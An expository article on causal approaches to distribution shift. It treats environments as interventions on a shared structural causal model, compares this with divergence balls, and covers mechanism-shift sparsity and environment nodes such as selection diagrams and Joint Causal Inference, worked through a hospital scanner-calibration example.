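# Modelling distribution shift as interventions on a causal graph, with the environment as a variable

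## Causal graphs, interventions and the prediction problem

An environment is a setting in which data are collected, such as a hospital, a laboratory condition or a year. Distribution shift occurs when the same variables have different joint distributions in two environments. It matters in statistics and machine learning because people train a predictor on data from some environments and then use it in others. The predictor estimates a target, Y, from covariates, X. Out-of-distribution prediction means predicting Y in an environment whose distribution differs from those of the training environments.

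A causal approach to this task assumes that all environments share a single network of causes and effects, and that each environment changes some parts of it and leaves the rest unchanged.

### Why a predictor can fail in a new environment

Ordinary statistical learning assumes that past and future cases are independent draws from one distribution. Under that assumption, suitable algorithms converge to the lowest achievable error with enough data. But Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) stress in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* that a statistical model's predictions are accurate only under identical experimental conditions. They mention a system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, whose accuracy depended on socio-economic factors in the Thai clinics that used it.

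A learning algorithm uses any association that lowers the error on the training data, and some associations are much more fragile than others. In *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) give the example of an insurer that predicts who will file a claim from two covariates, the number of safety features in a car and the car's colour. Both correlate with claims, but only the safety features affect them. Once customers can look up quotes, they may install safety features, which lowers both the predicted and the true probability of a claim, or choose a different colour, which may lower only the prediction. The association between colour and claims was real in the insurer's old data, but it weakens once drivers start choosing colours to lower their premiums.

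Some shifts do little harm to prediction. Schölkopf and colleagues compare weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The distribution of station altitudes differs between the two countries, and so does the joint distribution of altitude and temperature. But altitude affects temperature through the same physics in both countries, so a rule for predicting temperature from altitude in one should work almost unchanged in the other. A rule for predicting altitude from temperature may not, because it also depends on how common each altitude is.

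No predictor comes with any guarantee unless there is some limit on how environments may differ. Suppose a covariate x has the same distribution in two hospitals, and Y equals x in one and x + K in the other. Any prediction from x is off by at least K/2 in one of them, and K can be arbitrarily large. More data from hospitals already observed would not help, because it has no bearing on which of the two comes next. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021) state more generally, in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, that generalisation is impossible if the test distribution may be arbitrary.

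The modeller must choose how to restrict the differences between the training and test distributions. A common approach is to allow every distribution within a fixed distance of the training distribution, using a measure such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence or the Wasserstein distance. Christiansen and colleagues instead allow the distributions that arise when certain parts of the data-generating process change. This requires the modeller to specify those parts, but it includes some distributions that are very far from the training distribution by any usual metric.

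### Structural causal models

A structural causal model describes the parts as equations, one for each variable:

$$V_i := f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, N_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, n.$$

Here PA_i is the set of parents of V_i, its direct causes among the other variables, and N_i is a noise variable that covers all remaining influences. The sign := marks an assignment, so the right-hand side produces the left-hand side and the equation cannot be rearranged as in algebra. The model also includes a distribution for the noises, which are independent. If two noises were dependent, the model would be missing a common cause.

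The causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each parent to its child. The descendants of a variable are all the variables one can reach from it by following arrows. In the standard case the graph has no cycles, so one can generate data by drawing the noises and then computing each variable after its parents.

Take a hospital that records three quantities for each patient: exposure to some harmful substance (X1), the severity of the resulting disease (Y) and the reading of a scanner (X2). Suppose that

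$$X_1 := N_1, \qquad Y := X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 := cY + N_2,$$

where the three noises are independent and standard normal (mean 0, variance 1). The graph is X1 → Y → X2. Exposure is the only parent of severity, and the scanner reading is its only descendant. The number c is the calibration of the scanner. It differs between hospitals, and nothing else does. The task is to predict severity from exposure and the reading in a hospital whose calibration may be new.

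The equations determine all the correlations. Severity has variance 2, the reading has variance 2c² + 1, and their covariance is 2c. The correlation between severity and reading is about 0.82 when c = 1, 0 when c = 0, and about −0.82 when c = −1, which represents a scanner whose scale runs backwards. The correlation between exposure and severity is about 0.71 in every hospital.

Because the noises are independent, the joint distribution splits into one factor per variable:

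$$P(V_1, \dots, V_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(V_i \mid \mathrm{PA}_i).$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) factors the joint distribution in two steps. It first orders the variables so that causes come before effects, and writes the joint distribution as a product in which each variable depends on all earlier ones. It then drops the earlier variables that are not parents, because they make no further difference once the parents' values are known. Each resulting factor is a mechanism, the conditional distribution that produces one variable from its parents.

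In the hospital example, the factors are P(X1), P(Y | X1) and P(X2 | Y), and c appears only in the last. Other factorisations of the same distribution are equally valid mathematically, but a change in c can alter several of their factors. For example, starting from the reading X2 gives the factors P(X2), P(Y | X2) and P(X1 | Y). The first has variance 2c² + 1. The second has a mean of 2c/(2c² + 1) times the reading, so the slope is 2/3 when c = 1 and 4/9 when c = 2. Two of the three factors depend on c, although the hospitals differ in only one respect. Schölkopf and colleagues call factorisations of this kind entangled.

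### Interventions and modularity

An intervention replaces one or more equations and keeps the others. It may set a variable to a constant, or only change how the variable depends on its parents, as a new scanner calibration does. The resulting set of equations generates the distribution after the intervention.

Setting a variable differs from observing it. Weichwald and Peters (2020), in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, give an example with three variables and standard normal noises:

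$$Z_2 := N_2, \qquad Z_1 := Z_2 + N_1, \qquad Z_3 := Z_1 + 5Z_2 + N_3.$$

Among cases where Z1 equals a, the mean of Z3 is 3.5a, because a high Z1 is a sign of a high Z2, which strongly raises Z3. If an experimenter sets Z1 to a, then Z2 keeps its usual distribution and the mean of Z3 is only a. However, the distribution of Z3 given both its parents is the same in both situations.

That stability comes from an assumption, called modularity or autonomy, that replacing one mechanism leaves the others intact. In *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus* (2014), the computer scientist Judea Pearl credits the idea to a 1943 paper by Haavelmo, a Norwegian economist. Haavelmo imagined a government that adjusts its spending to hold national income at a given level. To calculate consumption under this policy, he modified the equation for income and left those for consumption and investment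 unchanged. In 1960, Strotz and Wold deleted the equation altogether instead of modifying it. In the 1990s, Pearl and others represented this deletion in graphs by removing the arrows that point into the manipulated variable.

Modularity lets a researcher treat each environment as an intervention on one shared model. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of wildlife cameras, treating differences in equipment, lighting and species prevalence between camera sites as interventions. Weichwald and Peters make a similar proposal for brain data, where the environments are people or recording days and are "presumably not arbitrarily different". For instance, one might assume that alcohol affects brain activity differently from person to person, but that certain brain signals affect reaction time in the same way in everyone.

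Modularity may not hold in a given system. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that the macroeconomic models of the time had failed because the relationships in them changed when policy changed. Pearl replies that an intervention with side effects is an intervention on several mechanisms, and that the modeller has to represent it as one. This preserves the formalism but makes the modeller's job harder. For example, a hospital with a different scanner may also admit different patients and treat them differently, and the modeller has to know this for the model to be useful.

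### Reading independence off the graph

Even without the functions, the graph implies that some variables are independent of others. The d-separation criterion (the d stands for "directional") identifies these independences based on how dependence travels through three small arrangements of arrows.

A chain is an arrangement like X1 → Y → X2. Exposure (X1) influences the scanner reading (X2) through severity (Y), so the two are dependent unless c = 0. Among patients of equal severity, they are independent (X1 ⊥ X2 | Y), because the reading responds only to severity and exposure adds no further information about it.

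In a fork, two variables share a common cause. Across Europe, the frequency of storks predicts human birth rates reasonably well. If economic development drives both, the graph is storks ← development → births. Storks and births are then dependent overall but independent among countries at the same level of development, provided nothing else connects them.

In a collider, the middle variable is a common effect, and conditioning on it creates dependence instead of removing it. Severity in the hospital example has two causes, exposure and the noise N_Y, which can be thought of as unrecorded susceptibility (X1 → Y ← N_Y). The two causes are independent across all patients. But severity is their sum, so among patients with severity 1, a patient with exposure 3 must have susceptibility −2. The tutorial *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000) calls this "explaining away": given the common effect, evidence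 for one cause makes the other less likely. Conditioning on a descendant of the collider also creates dependence, so selecting patients by scanner reading has a weaker version of the same effect (again unless c = 0).

The general rule combines these cases. A path is any sequence of arrows that links two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A set of variables S blocks a path if either of these holds:

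- the path has a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in S;
- the path has a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in S.

If S blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given S.

The converse can fail because the effects along two open paths may cancel exactly, leaving the variables independent even though the graph connects them. For linear models, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proof that the coefficients that produce this cancellation form a set of measure zero, so it would be a coincidence. Faithfulness is the assumption that no such cancellation occurs.

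A second limitation is that different graphs can imply the same independences. The chain X1 → Y → X2, the reversed chain X1 ← Y ← X2 and the fork X1 ← Y → X2 all imply only that X1 and X2 are independent given Y. Independence tests on data from a single hospital therefore cannot determine which way the arrows point. Schölkopf and colleagues note that learning causal relations often requires experiments or data from several environments.

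### Worst-case risk

What remains is to say what counts as a good predictor. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, separates the environments in the data from a larger set, here written 𝓕, that also includes environments nobody has observed. With data from ten countries, 𝓕 might contain every country in the world. With economic data up to today, it might contain all future periods as well. The goal is a predictor f that does well in the least favourable member of 𝓕:

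$$\min_{f}\ \sup_{e \in \mathcal{F}}\ \mathbb{E}_e\!\left[(Y - f(X))^2\right].$$

The expectation is the mean squared prediction error in environment e. The supremum over e (the maximum, where there is one) is the worst-case risk of f. Bühlmann states the problem for linear predictors. Christiansen and colleagues use the general form, with a set of interventions as 𝓕, and point out that a minimising f may not exist or be unique.

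For the hospitals, an environment is a value of c. The training data might come from hospitals with c = 1 and c = 1.5, while 𝓕 contains every c between 0.5 and 2, or every real number. The second choice of 𝓕 is much more demanding, because any linear predictor that gives weight to the scanner reading has unbounded error over all real c. Choosing 𝓕 is therefore a substantive assumption. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) includes this choice in its definition of a structural causal model, which consists of a graph, a set of functions and a class of interventions.

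One could minimise the average error instead, but that requires probabilities for future environments, which are seldom available. In the insurance example, the company may not know what its customers want. Kühne and colleagues observe that the worst-case risk over all the interventions open to customers is an upper bound on the company's actual risk, whatever the customers' aim. Minimising the worst-case risk makes a predictor cautious, and one that guards against every possible calibration may lose accuracy to protect against scanners that no hospital would install.

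Christiansen and colleagues treat the graph as a technical device. It has to reproduce the training distribution and generate the right test distributions under intervention, but its other causal implications may be wrong. They illustrate this with a model of the same shape as the hospital example, in which environments add a constant to X2. One can replace the arrow from Y to X2 with a hidden common cause of both, the noise N_Y, by setting X2 := c(X1 + N_Y) + N2. This leaves the training distribution and all the shifted distributions unchanged, so for this prediction problem it makes no difference which of the two graphs is true.

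## Describing a shift by the mechanisms that change

If environment e replaces the mechanisms of a set of variables $I_e$, the joint distribution there is

$$P^e(V_1, \dots, V_n) = \prod_{i \in I_e} P^e(V_i \mid \mathrm{PA}_i) \prod_{i \notin I_e} P(V_i \mid \mathrm{PA}_i).$$

Only the factors in the first product carry the index e. Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, use this factorisation for data in which nobody knows which mechanisms changed. For the hospitals it is

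$$P^e(X_1, Y, X_2) = P(X_1)\,P(Y \mid X_1)\,P^e(X_2 \mid Y),$$

and the whole difference between two hospitals comes down to the scanner calibration c.

### How one change spreads

A change in one mechanism can alter many statistics. Suppose one hospital has c = 1 and another has c = 2. Everything that involves only exposure (X1) and severity (Y) is the same in both, but most distributions that involve the reading (X2) differ:

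| Distribution | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | variance 3 | variance 9 |
| Reading given exposure | mean X1, variance 2 | mean 2X1, variance 5 |
| Severity given reading | mean 0.67X2, variance 0.67 | mean 0.44X2, variance 0.22 |
| Exposure given reading | mean 0.33X2, variance 0.67 | mean 0.22X2, variance 0.56 |
| Severity given both | mean 0.5X1 + 0.5X2, variance 0.5 | mean 0.2X1 + 0.4X2, variance 0.2 |

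The mean in the last row is the best predictor of severity from both covariates. The first hospital's formula has a mean squared error of 0.5 in the second hospital, where the best formula has 0.2, even though severity arises in the same way in both hospitals.

The same happens in larger systems. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, show that changing a variable's mechanism can alter the marginal distribution of every descendant of that variable, while the distribution of Y given all its parents stays fixed as long as Y's own mechanism does. *Causal Network Discovery from Interventional Count Data with Latent Linear DAGs* (2026) makes the same point about gene activity, where an intervention on one gene can shift the means of many genes downstream. A researcher who compared genes one at a time would find many differences that all came from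 that one intervention.

Perry and colleagues prove a sharper result for two variables. If X causes Y, then a change in either P(X) or P(Y | X) changes both factors of the reverse factorisation, P(Y) and P(X | Y). The proof assumes faithfulness, which rules out coincidences that leave one of these factors exactly unchanged. One such coincidence occurs in the scanner example, where moving c from 1 to −1 reverses the relation between severity and reading but leaves the variance of the reading at 3.

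### Kinds of intervention

A hard intervention sets a variable to a value and cuts it off from its parents. A soft intervention changes how the variable responds to them. For linear models, Du and Xiang (2022), in *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response*, distinguish soft interventions on the mean of the noise, on its variance and on the coefficients. More generally, an environment may replace the whole conditional distribution. Each kind has a different effect on the prediction of severity from the reading alone:

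| Intervention on the scanner | New equation or distribution | Best linear prediction of severity |
|---|---|---|
| Set a value | X2 := a | 0, whatever the reading |
| Shift the mean | X2 := cY + δ + N2 | 2c(X2 − δ)/(2c² + 1) |
| Change the noise variance to s² | X2 := cY + sN2 | 2cX2/(2c² + s²) |
| Change the coefficient to c′ | X2 := c′Y + N2 | 2c′X2/(2c′² + 1) |
| Replace the conditional distribution | X2 drawn from a new P^e(X2 ∣ Y) | depends on the new distribution |

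A mean shift is easy to correct, because subtracting δ from each reading restores the old rule. No correction is possible if the scanner is stuck at one value, because its readings no longer contain information about severity. In genetics, a knockout corresponds to removing all the incoming effects on a gene, and partial suppression corresponds to a soft intervention.

For a variable with finitely many values, a matrix can represent the change. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, use such matrices to study agents that must act without seeing the full state of their surroundings. Their stochastic shift σ has a matrix whose entry p_ij is the probability that the shift turns value x_i into x_j, so each row sums to 1. The new distribution is

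$$P(X = x_j \mid \mathrm{PA}; \sigma) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_{ij}\, P(X = x_i \mid \mathrm{PA}).$$

In their three-state example, X is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and the shift turns each 3 into a 1 or a 2 with equal probability:

$$A_\sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \left(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13\right) \longmapsto \left(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0\right).$$

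A hospital might cause such a shift by abolishing the third of three severity grades and dividing those patients evenly between the other two.

For any starting distribution and any target, some matrix turns the first into the second, such as the one whose rows all equal the target. This holds for each setting of the parents separately. A single matrix for all settings is more restrictive, because it cannot make X depend on a parent that X did not depend on before.

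The distributions before and after a shift do not always determine the matrix. Ceriscioli and Mohan give the example of a fair coin that lands heads three times in four after some alteration. The alteration may have kept every head and turned half the tails into heads, or it may have turned half the heads into tails and every tail into a head. Both fit the data, but for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the first shift gives 95% heads and the second gives 55%. Observing the same shift on a second coin with a different bias would identify the matrix.

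### Covariate, label and concept shift

Much of machine learning classifies shifts by the part of P(X, Y) that changes, without reference to causes. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, describe four types:

- In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) does not, as when a model trained on younger patients meets older ones.
- In concept shift, P(Y | X) changes and P(X) does not. New treatment protocols can have this effect.
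- In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) does not. A disease may be more common in one hospital but have the same symptoms.
- In anticausal feature shift, P(X | Y) changes and P(Y) does not, as when new imaging equipment represents the same pathology differently.

Which mechanism moved depends on the direction of causation, as Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, explain for a single cause and a single effect:

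| What changed | If X causes Y | If Y causes X |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of the cause | P(X): covariate shift | P(Y): label shift |
| Mechanism of the effect | P(Y ∣ X): concept shift, in the loose sense that ignores P(X) | P(X ∣ Y): anticausal feature shift |

If X causes Y, label shift would require P(X) and P(Y | X) to change together in exactly the way that keeps P(X | Y) fixed. Perry and colleagues show that changing only one of the two does not keep P(X | Y) fixed, except by coincidence. Similarly, if Y causes X, covariate shift would require P(Y) and P(X | Y) to change together in exactly the way that keeps P(Y | X) fixed.

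For example, suppose a test is positive in 90% of people who have a disease and 10% of people who do not. Where 10% of patients are ill, half of those who test positive are ill. Where 50% of patients are ill, 90% of those who test positive are ill. The test works identically in both places, but P(Y | X), the probability of disease given the test result, changes because the disease causes the result. If X were instead an exposure that causes the disease, a change in how many people are exposed would not change the risk of disease given exposure.

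The 2012 paper assumes that the mechanism contains no information about the distribution of the cause, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. Unlabelled covariate data improve the estimate of P(X), but under this assumption they should not help to learn P(Y | X) if X causes Y. They may help if Y causes X. Schölkopf and colleagues tested this on regression datasets from an earlier study, which they sorted by causal direction before the analysis. Unlabelled data reduced the error in all seven datasets where the target caused some covariates or shared a hidden cause with them (p = 0.016). In nine datasets where the covariates were causes, there was usually little improvement (p = 0.65). This support is modest because the sorting was a matter of judgement and nine datasets are too few to rule out a small benefit.

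A fitted predictor may need to change even under true covariate shift. With limited data, a learning algorithm may produce a simple function that fits well only where the training data were dense. Barboza and colleagues simulated data streams in which only the distribution of a root variable (one with no parents) changed. Classifiers refitted to successive stretches of data still gave different probabilities for Y, perhaps because a simple classifier approximates a curved boundary differently in different regions.

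Real covariates often include both causes and effects of the target. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) points out that covariate shift then holds only if the environment does not act directly on the effects. In the hospital example, the best prediction from both covariates is (X1 + cX2)/(1 + c²). This formula stays the same in a hospital whose patients have had more exposure, but changes in one with a different scanner.

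The classical labels also group shifts with different origins. As Butler and colleagues note, P(Y | X) may change because the mechanism of Y changed, because an unrecorded common cause has a new distribution, or because of how patients entered the data. Suppose an unrecorded H with variance v affects both variables, with X := H + N_X and Y := X + H + N_Y, where N_X and N_Y each have variance 1. The slope of Y on X is 1 + v/(v + 1), so it rises from 1.5 to 1.75 when v goes from 1 to 3, even though the equations for X and Y have not changed.

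Misidentifying the mechanism that changed leads to the wrong remedy. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails in a second hospital because the monitoring equipment is different. The investigators try importance weighting, which gives more weight to training cases that resemble the new hospital's patients, but they need to recalibrate the measurements instead. In the scanner example, the variance of the reading rises from 3 to 9 when c goes from 1 to 2. Anyone who treats this as covariate shift keeps the old P(Y | X2) and must conclude that the variance of severity has risen from 2 to about 4.7, when it is still 2.

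### Comparison with a ball around the training distribution

In *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) observe that a ball of distributions around the training distribution limits the size of a shift but doesn't specify how it arises. A ball large enough to cover the relevant shifts may also include shifts that the data-generating process cannot produce, while a smaller ball may leave out relevant ones.

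The Kullback–Leibler divergence between hospitals with calibrations c and c′ is (c′ − c)². If training took place at c = 1, a ball around the training distribution must have radius 4 to reach c = −1. A hospital with the old scanner, where patients are δ units more severely ill at every level of exposure, has divergence δ²/2 from the training distribution. The same ball therefore includes δ = √8, or about 2.8, which is twice the standard deviation of severity.

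Suppose the predictor is exposure alone. Its mean squared error is 1 for every calibration, but its worst-case error over the ball is at least 9. If hospitals differ only in their scanners, the higher error comes from distributions that no hospital has. Yet no ball of this type contains a hospital whose scanner is stuck at one value, because the divergence is then infinite.

*Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) warns that protecting against every distribution in a ball can make predictions too conservative, especially in high dimensions. *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (2024) compares a ball-based method with one that uses the structure of the shift, on a toy decision problem where the over-cautious answer is zero. As the shift grows, the structure-based method becomes less likely to return zero and the ball-based method more likely.

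But a ball of distributions requires no causal knowledge. If hospitals differ in how severity arises, a modeller who allowed only the scanners to vary has left out a shift that a ball might have covered. Some methods combine the two approaches. *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts* (2021) represents shifts with both divergences and interventions, and *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (2025) builds the structural equations into the set of distributions.

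One can also vary chosen conditional distributions, whether or not they are mechanisms. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) allows this, but gives an example where a supposed change in laboratory testing would alter the patients' age distribution. The worst-case loss can still be computed, although no real change in testing would produce that distribution.

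### How much of the causal model must be true

Christiansen and colleagues only require the model to reproduce the training and test distributions, which is why a hidden common cause could replace the arrow from severity to the reading. But the substitute model is only guaranteed to match the original under the interventions being considered. Suppose a treatment sets severity to 0. In the original model the reading becomes N2, but in the substitute it remains c(X1 + N_Y) + N2, because severity no longer affects it. The two models therefore give the same predictions for a new scanner but not for a new treatment. Some causal models also cannot be rewritten in the form that Christiansen and colleagues analyse. Their analysis excludes direct interventions on Y, and when the original model has hidden variables, rewriting it may turn an intervention on a covariate into an intervention on a hidden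 variable, which their results do not cover.

### The assumption that few mechanisms change

Interventions restrict the possible distributions only if some mechanisms stay fixed. If every mechanism can change arbitrarily, the joint distribution can become any distribution compatible with the graph. The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis holds that only a few mechanisms change between environments. Perry and colleagues formalise it weakly, requiring that at least one mechanism changes and at least one does not. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) assumes that each variable's mechanism differs between two environments with probability below one half, and that these changes occur independently across variables.

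If the hypothesis is true, counting changes can help find the graph. Data from one hospital cannot distinguish X1 → Y → X2 from the reversed chain. But between hospitals with c = 1 and c = 2, one factor changes in the true factorisation and two change in the reversed one. Perry and colleagues count the changed factors over all pairs of environments and prove that the true graph minimises the count. With enough sparsely changing environments, it is very likely to be the only graph that does. They compare pairs because every mechanism may change somewhere in a large group of hospitals, even if any two hospitals differ in only a few.

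When every mechanism changes, all the factors change whichever way the arrows are drawn, so counting the changed factors does not show which direction is correct. Prediction also becomes less reliable, because no mechanism learned in the old environments is sure to hold in the new one.

Sparsity also depends on the choice of variables. A new scanner changes one mechanism if the model treats the scanner's reading as a single variable, but may change thousands if every pixel is a variable. Unrecorded variables can make a sparse change look dense, since a shift in one hidden common cause may appear as shifts in several of its effects. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* therefore treats frequent joint shifts in a set of variables as evidence that a hidden variable may influence them.

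Butler and colleagues believe that several components of P(X, Y) usually change at once in healthcare, though they give no count of cases. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, propose a different model for such settings. They divide the space of outcomes into many small bins and multiply the probability of each by a random factor, so that every part of the distribution changes a little, including P(Y | X). Under this model there may be no invariant relationship, and importance weights may be unstable or undefined.

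They tested the idea by predicting incomes in other US states from Californian data, to which they gradually added data from Puerto Rico. With Washington as the target, the error rose as they did so, whether they weighted all cases equally or used importance weights. Their own method, which weights each source as a whole, gave Puerto Rico a weight near zero and avoided most of this increase. The failure of importance weighting is evidence against pure covariate shift between Puerto Rico and Washington, but it doesn't prove that every mechanism differs. One large change in how income depends on occupation or education could also cause this failure.

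## Drawing the environment as a node in the graph

A causal graph that includes the environment as a variable can show which mechanisms differ between environments, such as hospitals. One can then work out from the graph which distributions change from one hospital to the next.

### Building the enlarged graph

The construction takes four steps:

1. Pool the data by stacking the tables from all the environments into one.
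2. Add a column E that records which environment each row comes from.
3. Add a node E to the causal graph, with an arrow to each variable whose mechanism differs between environments.
4. Use d-separation to find out which variables are independent of E, and given which others.

Some methods use several columns instead of one. For example, *Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2024) keeps one dataset as a baseline and adds a yes-or-no column for each of the others.

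Independence from E means that nothing changes between environments. For a set S of covariates,

$$Y \perp E \mid X_S \iff P(Y \mid X_S, E = e) = P(Y \mid X_S, E = e') \ \text{ for all } e, e'.$$

A set with this property is an invariant set. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes* that an ordinary conditional independence test therefore also tests for invariance.

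In the hospital example only the scanner's calibration differs, so E has a single arrow, which points to the reading:

$$X_1 \to Y \to X_2 \leftarrow E.$$

The only path between severity and the environment is Y → X2 ← E, and X2 is a collider on it. There are four sets of covariates to check:

- **The empty set.** The collider is outside the set, so the path is closed and Y is independent of E. Severity has the same distribution in every hospital.
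- **{X1}.** Conditioning on exposure leaves the collider alone, so Y is independent of E given X1. Severity given exposure also has the same distribution everywhere.
- **{X2}.** Conditioning on the reading opens the path, and severity given the reading does differ between c = 1 and c = 2.
- **{X1, X2}.** The path is open here too, because knowing the exposure does not close it.

Other differences between hospitals give other arrows and other invariant sets:

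| Arrows from E | Empty set | {X1} | {X2} | {X1, X2} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the reading X2 | invariant | invariant | no | no |
| To exposure X1 | no | invariant | no | invariant |
| To both X1 and X2 | no | invariant | no | no |
| To severity Y | no | no | no | no |

Exposure, the only parent of Y, is an invariant set in every row but the last, where the mechanism of Y itself changes.

The graph does not show how large a change is. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example in which Y has ten causes and a variable W shares a hidden cause with Y. Another variable, Z, copies Y nine times out of ten and otherwise copies W. The distributions of the ten causes and of W differ between environments. Z alone is not an invariant set, because conditioning on it opens a path from the environment E through W to Y. Yet predicting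 Y from Z gives an error of 3% to 5% in all three environments, while predicting it from the ten causes gives 20% in each. Adding W to the ten causes gives errors of 1% and 4% in the two training environments and 49% in the new one.

Adding E can also identify the direction of the arrow between severity and the reading, which data from one hospital cannot determine. In the pooled data, severity is independent of E but becomes dependent on it given the reading. If E is not an effect of the other variables, this pattern requires a collider at X2, so the arrow must run from severity to the reading. The direction between exposure and severity remains unknown, because X1 → Y → X2 ← E and X1 ← Y → X2 ← E imply the same independences.

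This evidence exists only in the pooled data. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen, 2016) compares it to a randomised trial, where a difference between the two groups indicates that a treatment works. Looking for independences within each group separately would never reveal that difference.

One graph for all environments may contain arrows that are inactive in some of them. If one hospital's scanner has c = 0, its readings are independent of severity, but the pooled graph keeps the arrow from Y to X2 because the other scanners work. The pooled graph can also have a cycle when no single environment does. Mooij and colleagues give the example of a car, in which the engine drives the wheels when the car goes uphill and the wheels drive the engine when it goes downhill.

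### Versions of the node

Judea Pearl added nodes for interventions to causal graphs in 1993, and other versions followed. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Dawid, 2020) uses "regime indicators" to relate passive observation to deliberate treatment. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) uses "selection diagrams" to decide whether an experimental result from one population holds in another. Mooij and colleagues' Joint Causal Inference framework and Huang and colleagues' "surrogate variable" are meant for learning causal graphs from data.

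| Version | What the node stands for | Which arrows it may have |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl's intervention node | an instruction to set a variable, or to leave it alone | to that variable |
| Regime indicator (Dawid) | the choice between observing and intervening | to the variables the intervention sets |
| Selection node (Pearl and Bareinboim) | unrecorded factors that make two populations differ | to each variable whose mechanism may differ |
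| Context variable (Mooij and colleagues) | any recorded property of the environment | to the other variables and, unless the modeller rules it out, from them |
| Surrogate variable (Huang and colleagues) | a label or date that replaces hidden changing quantities | to each variable whose mechanism changes |

Pearl's node F has an extra value ∅ for "no intervention". The equation for the variable V that it controls is

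$$V := \begin{cases} f(\mathrm{PA}, N) & \text{if } F = \varnothing, \\ F & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Dawid's indicator works similarly. For a treatment T and a response Y, F_T = 1 means that everyone receives the treatment, F_T = 0 that nobody does, and F_T = ∅ that some outside source, such as patients and their doctors, makes the choice. The graph F_T → T → Y has no arrow from F_T to Y, so Y ⊥ F_T | T. Treated patients then have the same distribution of responses whether they chose the treatment or an experimenter imposed it. This fails if, for example, sicker patients choose the treatment more often. Dawid reads no causal claims into the graph beyond such independences, so an arrow between two ordinary variables need not mean that one affects the other. One indicator can also control several variables, as in a diagram in *Stochastic Mechanistic Interaction* (2013).

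Selection nodes can represent differences other than treatments. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) describes them as unobserved factors that can cause differences between populations. A selection node's position shows where the populations differ, as examples in *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) illustrate. The node points to age if two cities differ in their age distributions, and to another measured variable if they differ in how that variable depends on age. Despite its name, a selection node represents a difference between two populations, not how people enter a study.

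An arrow from a selection node to a variable means that the variable's mechanism may differ between environments. Leaving out the arrow assumes that the mechanism is the same, so a cautious modeller draws more arrows. Jalaldoust and colleagues use a separate selection node for each training environment, to mark how it may differ from the target. Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou (2026), in *Transportability without Graphs*, write the distributions in two populations as P(· | s) and P(· | s*), as if the selection nodes had been observed at two values. They look for covariates that separate the outcome from the selection nodes once an experimenter controls the treatment. Conditional on these covariates, the treatment has the same effect in both populations, and formulas for transporting results rely on this.

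Joint Causal Inference works without a baseline or an actual intervention. Its context variables may record a drug, a laboratory, the time of day or a patient's age, and the modeller decides what counts as context. The equations may depend on these variables in any way, which covers both hard and soft interventions. The user does not have to know which mechanisms changed, because a search for the graph can find the arrows that leave the context variables along with the other arrows.

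### The assumptions of Joint Causal Inference

Mooij and colleagues state four assumptions, of which only the first is compulsory:

- **One joint model.** A single structural causal model generates the environment variables and all the others.
- **Exogenous context.** None of the other variables affects an environment variable.
- **Unconfounded context.** No hidden common cause affects both an environment variable and one of the others.
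- **Generic context model.** Every pair of environment variables has a hidden common cause, and no environment variable affects another.

The environment variable E is exogenous if an experimenter chooses an intervention, applies it and only then takes measurements. Suppose instead that the treatment defines the environment, and a doctor examines the patient before choosing it. If the data include the examination results, E is not exogenous, because those results affected the choice, and the graph needs arrows from them to E.

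An unconfounded context is harder to justify, even with randomisation. Mooij and colleagues imagine an experimenter who tosses a coin to decide which plants receive sugar dissolved in water and which receive nothing. If only the sugar is recorded, the coin is a hidden common cause of sugar and growth, because it also decided which plants got water. Anyone who assumes an unconfounded context will conclude that sugar makes plants grow. The same error can happen in a drug trial without blinding, where treated patients may improve because they are under a doctor's care.

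The generic context model is false in many studies, since a laboratory may determine the temperature of its experiments. Assuming it anyway does little harm, because the aim is usually to learn about the system, not how the environment variables relate to one another. If the other three assumptions hold, one can replace the true relations among the environment variables with a single hidden cause that gives them the same joint distribution. Mooij and colleagues prove that this replacement doesn't change the system's distribution, even under hard interventions on the system's variables. With only one environment variable, the assumption holds automatically.

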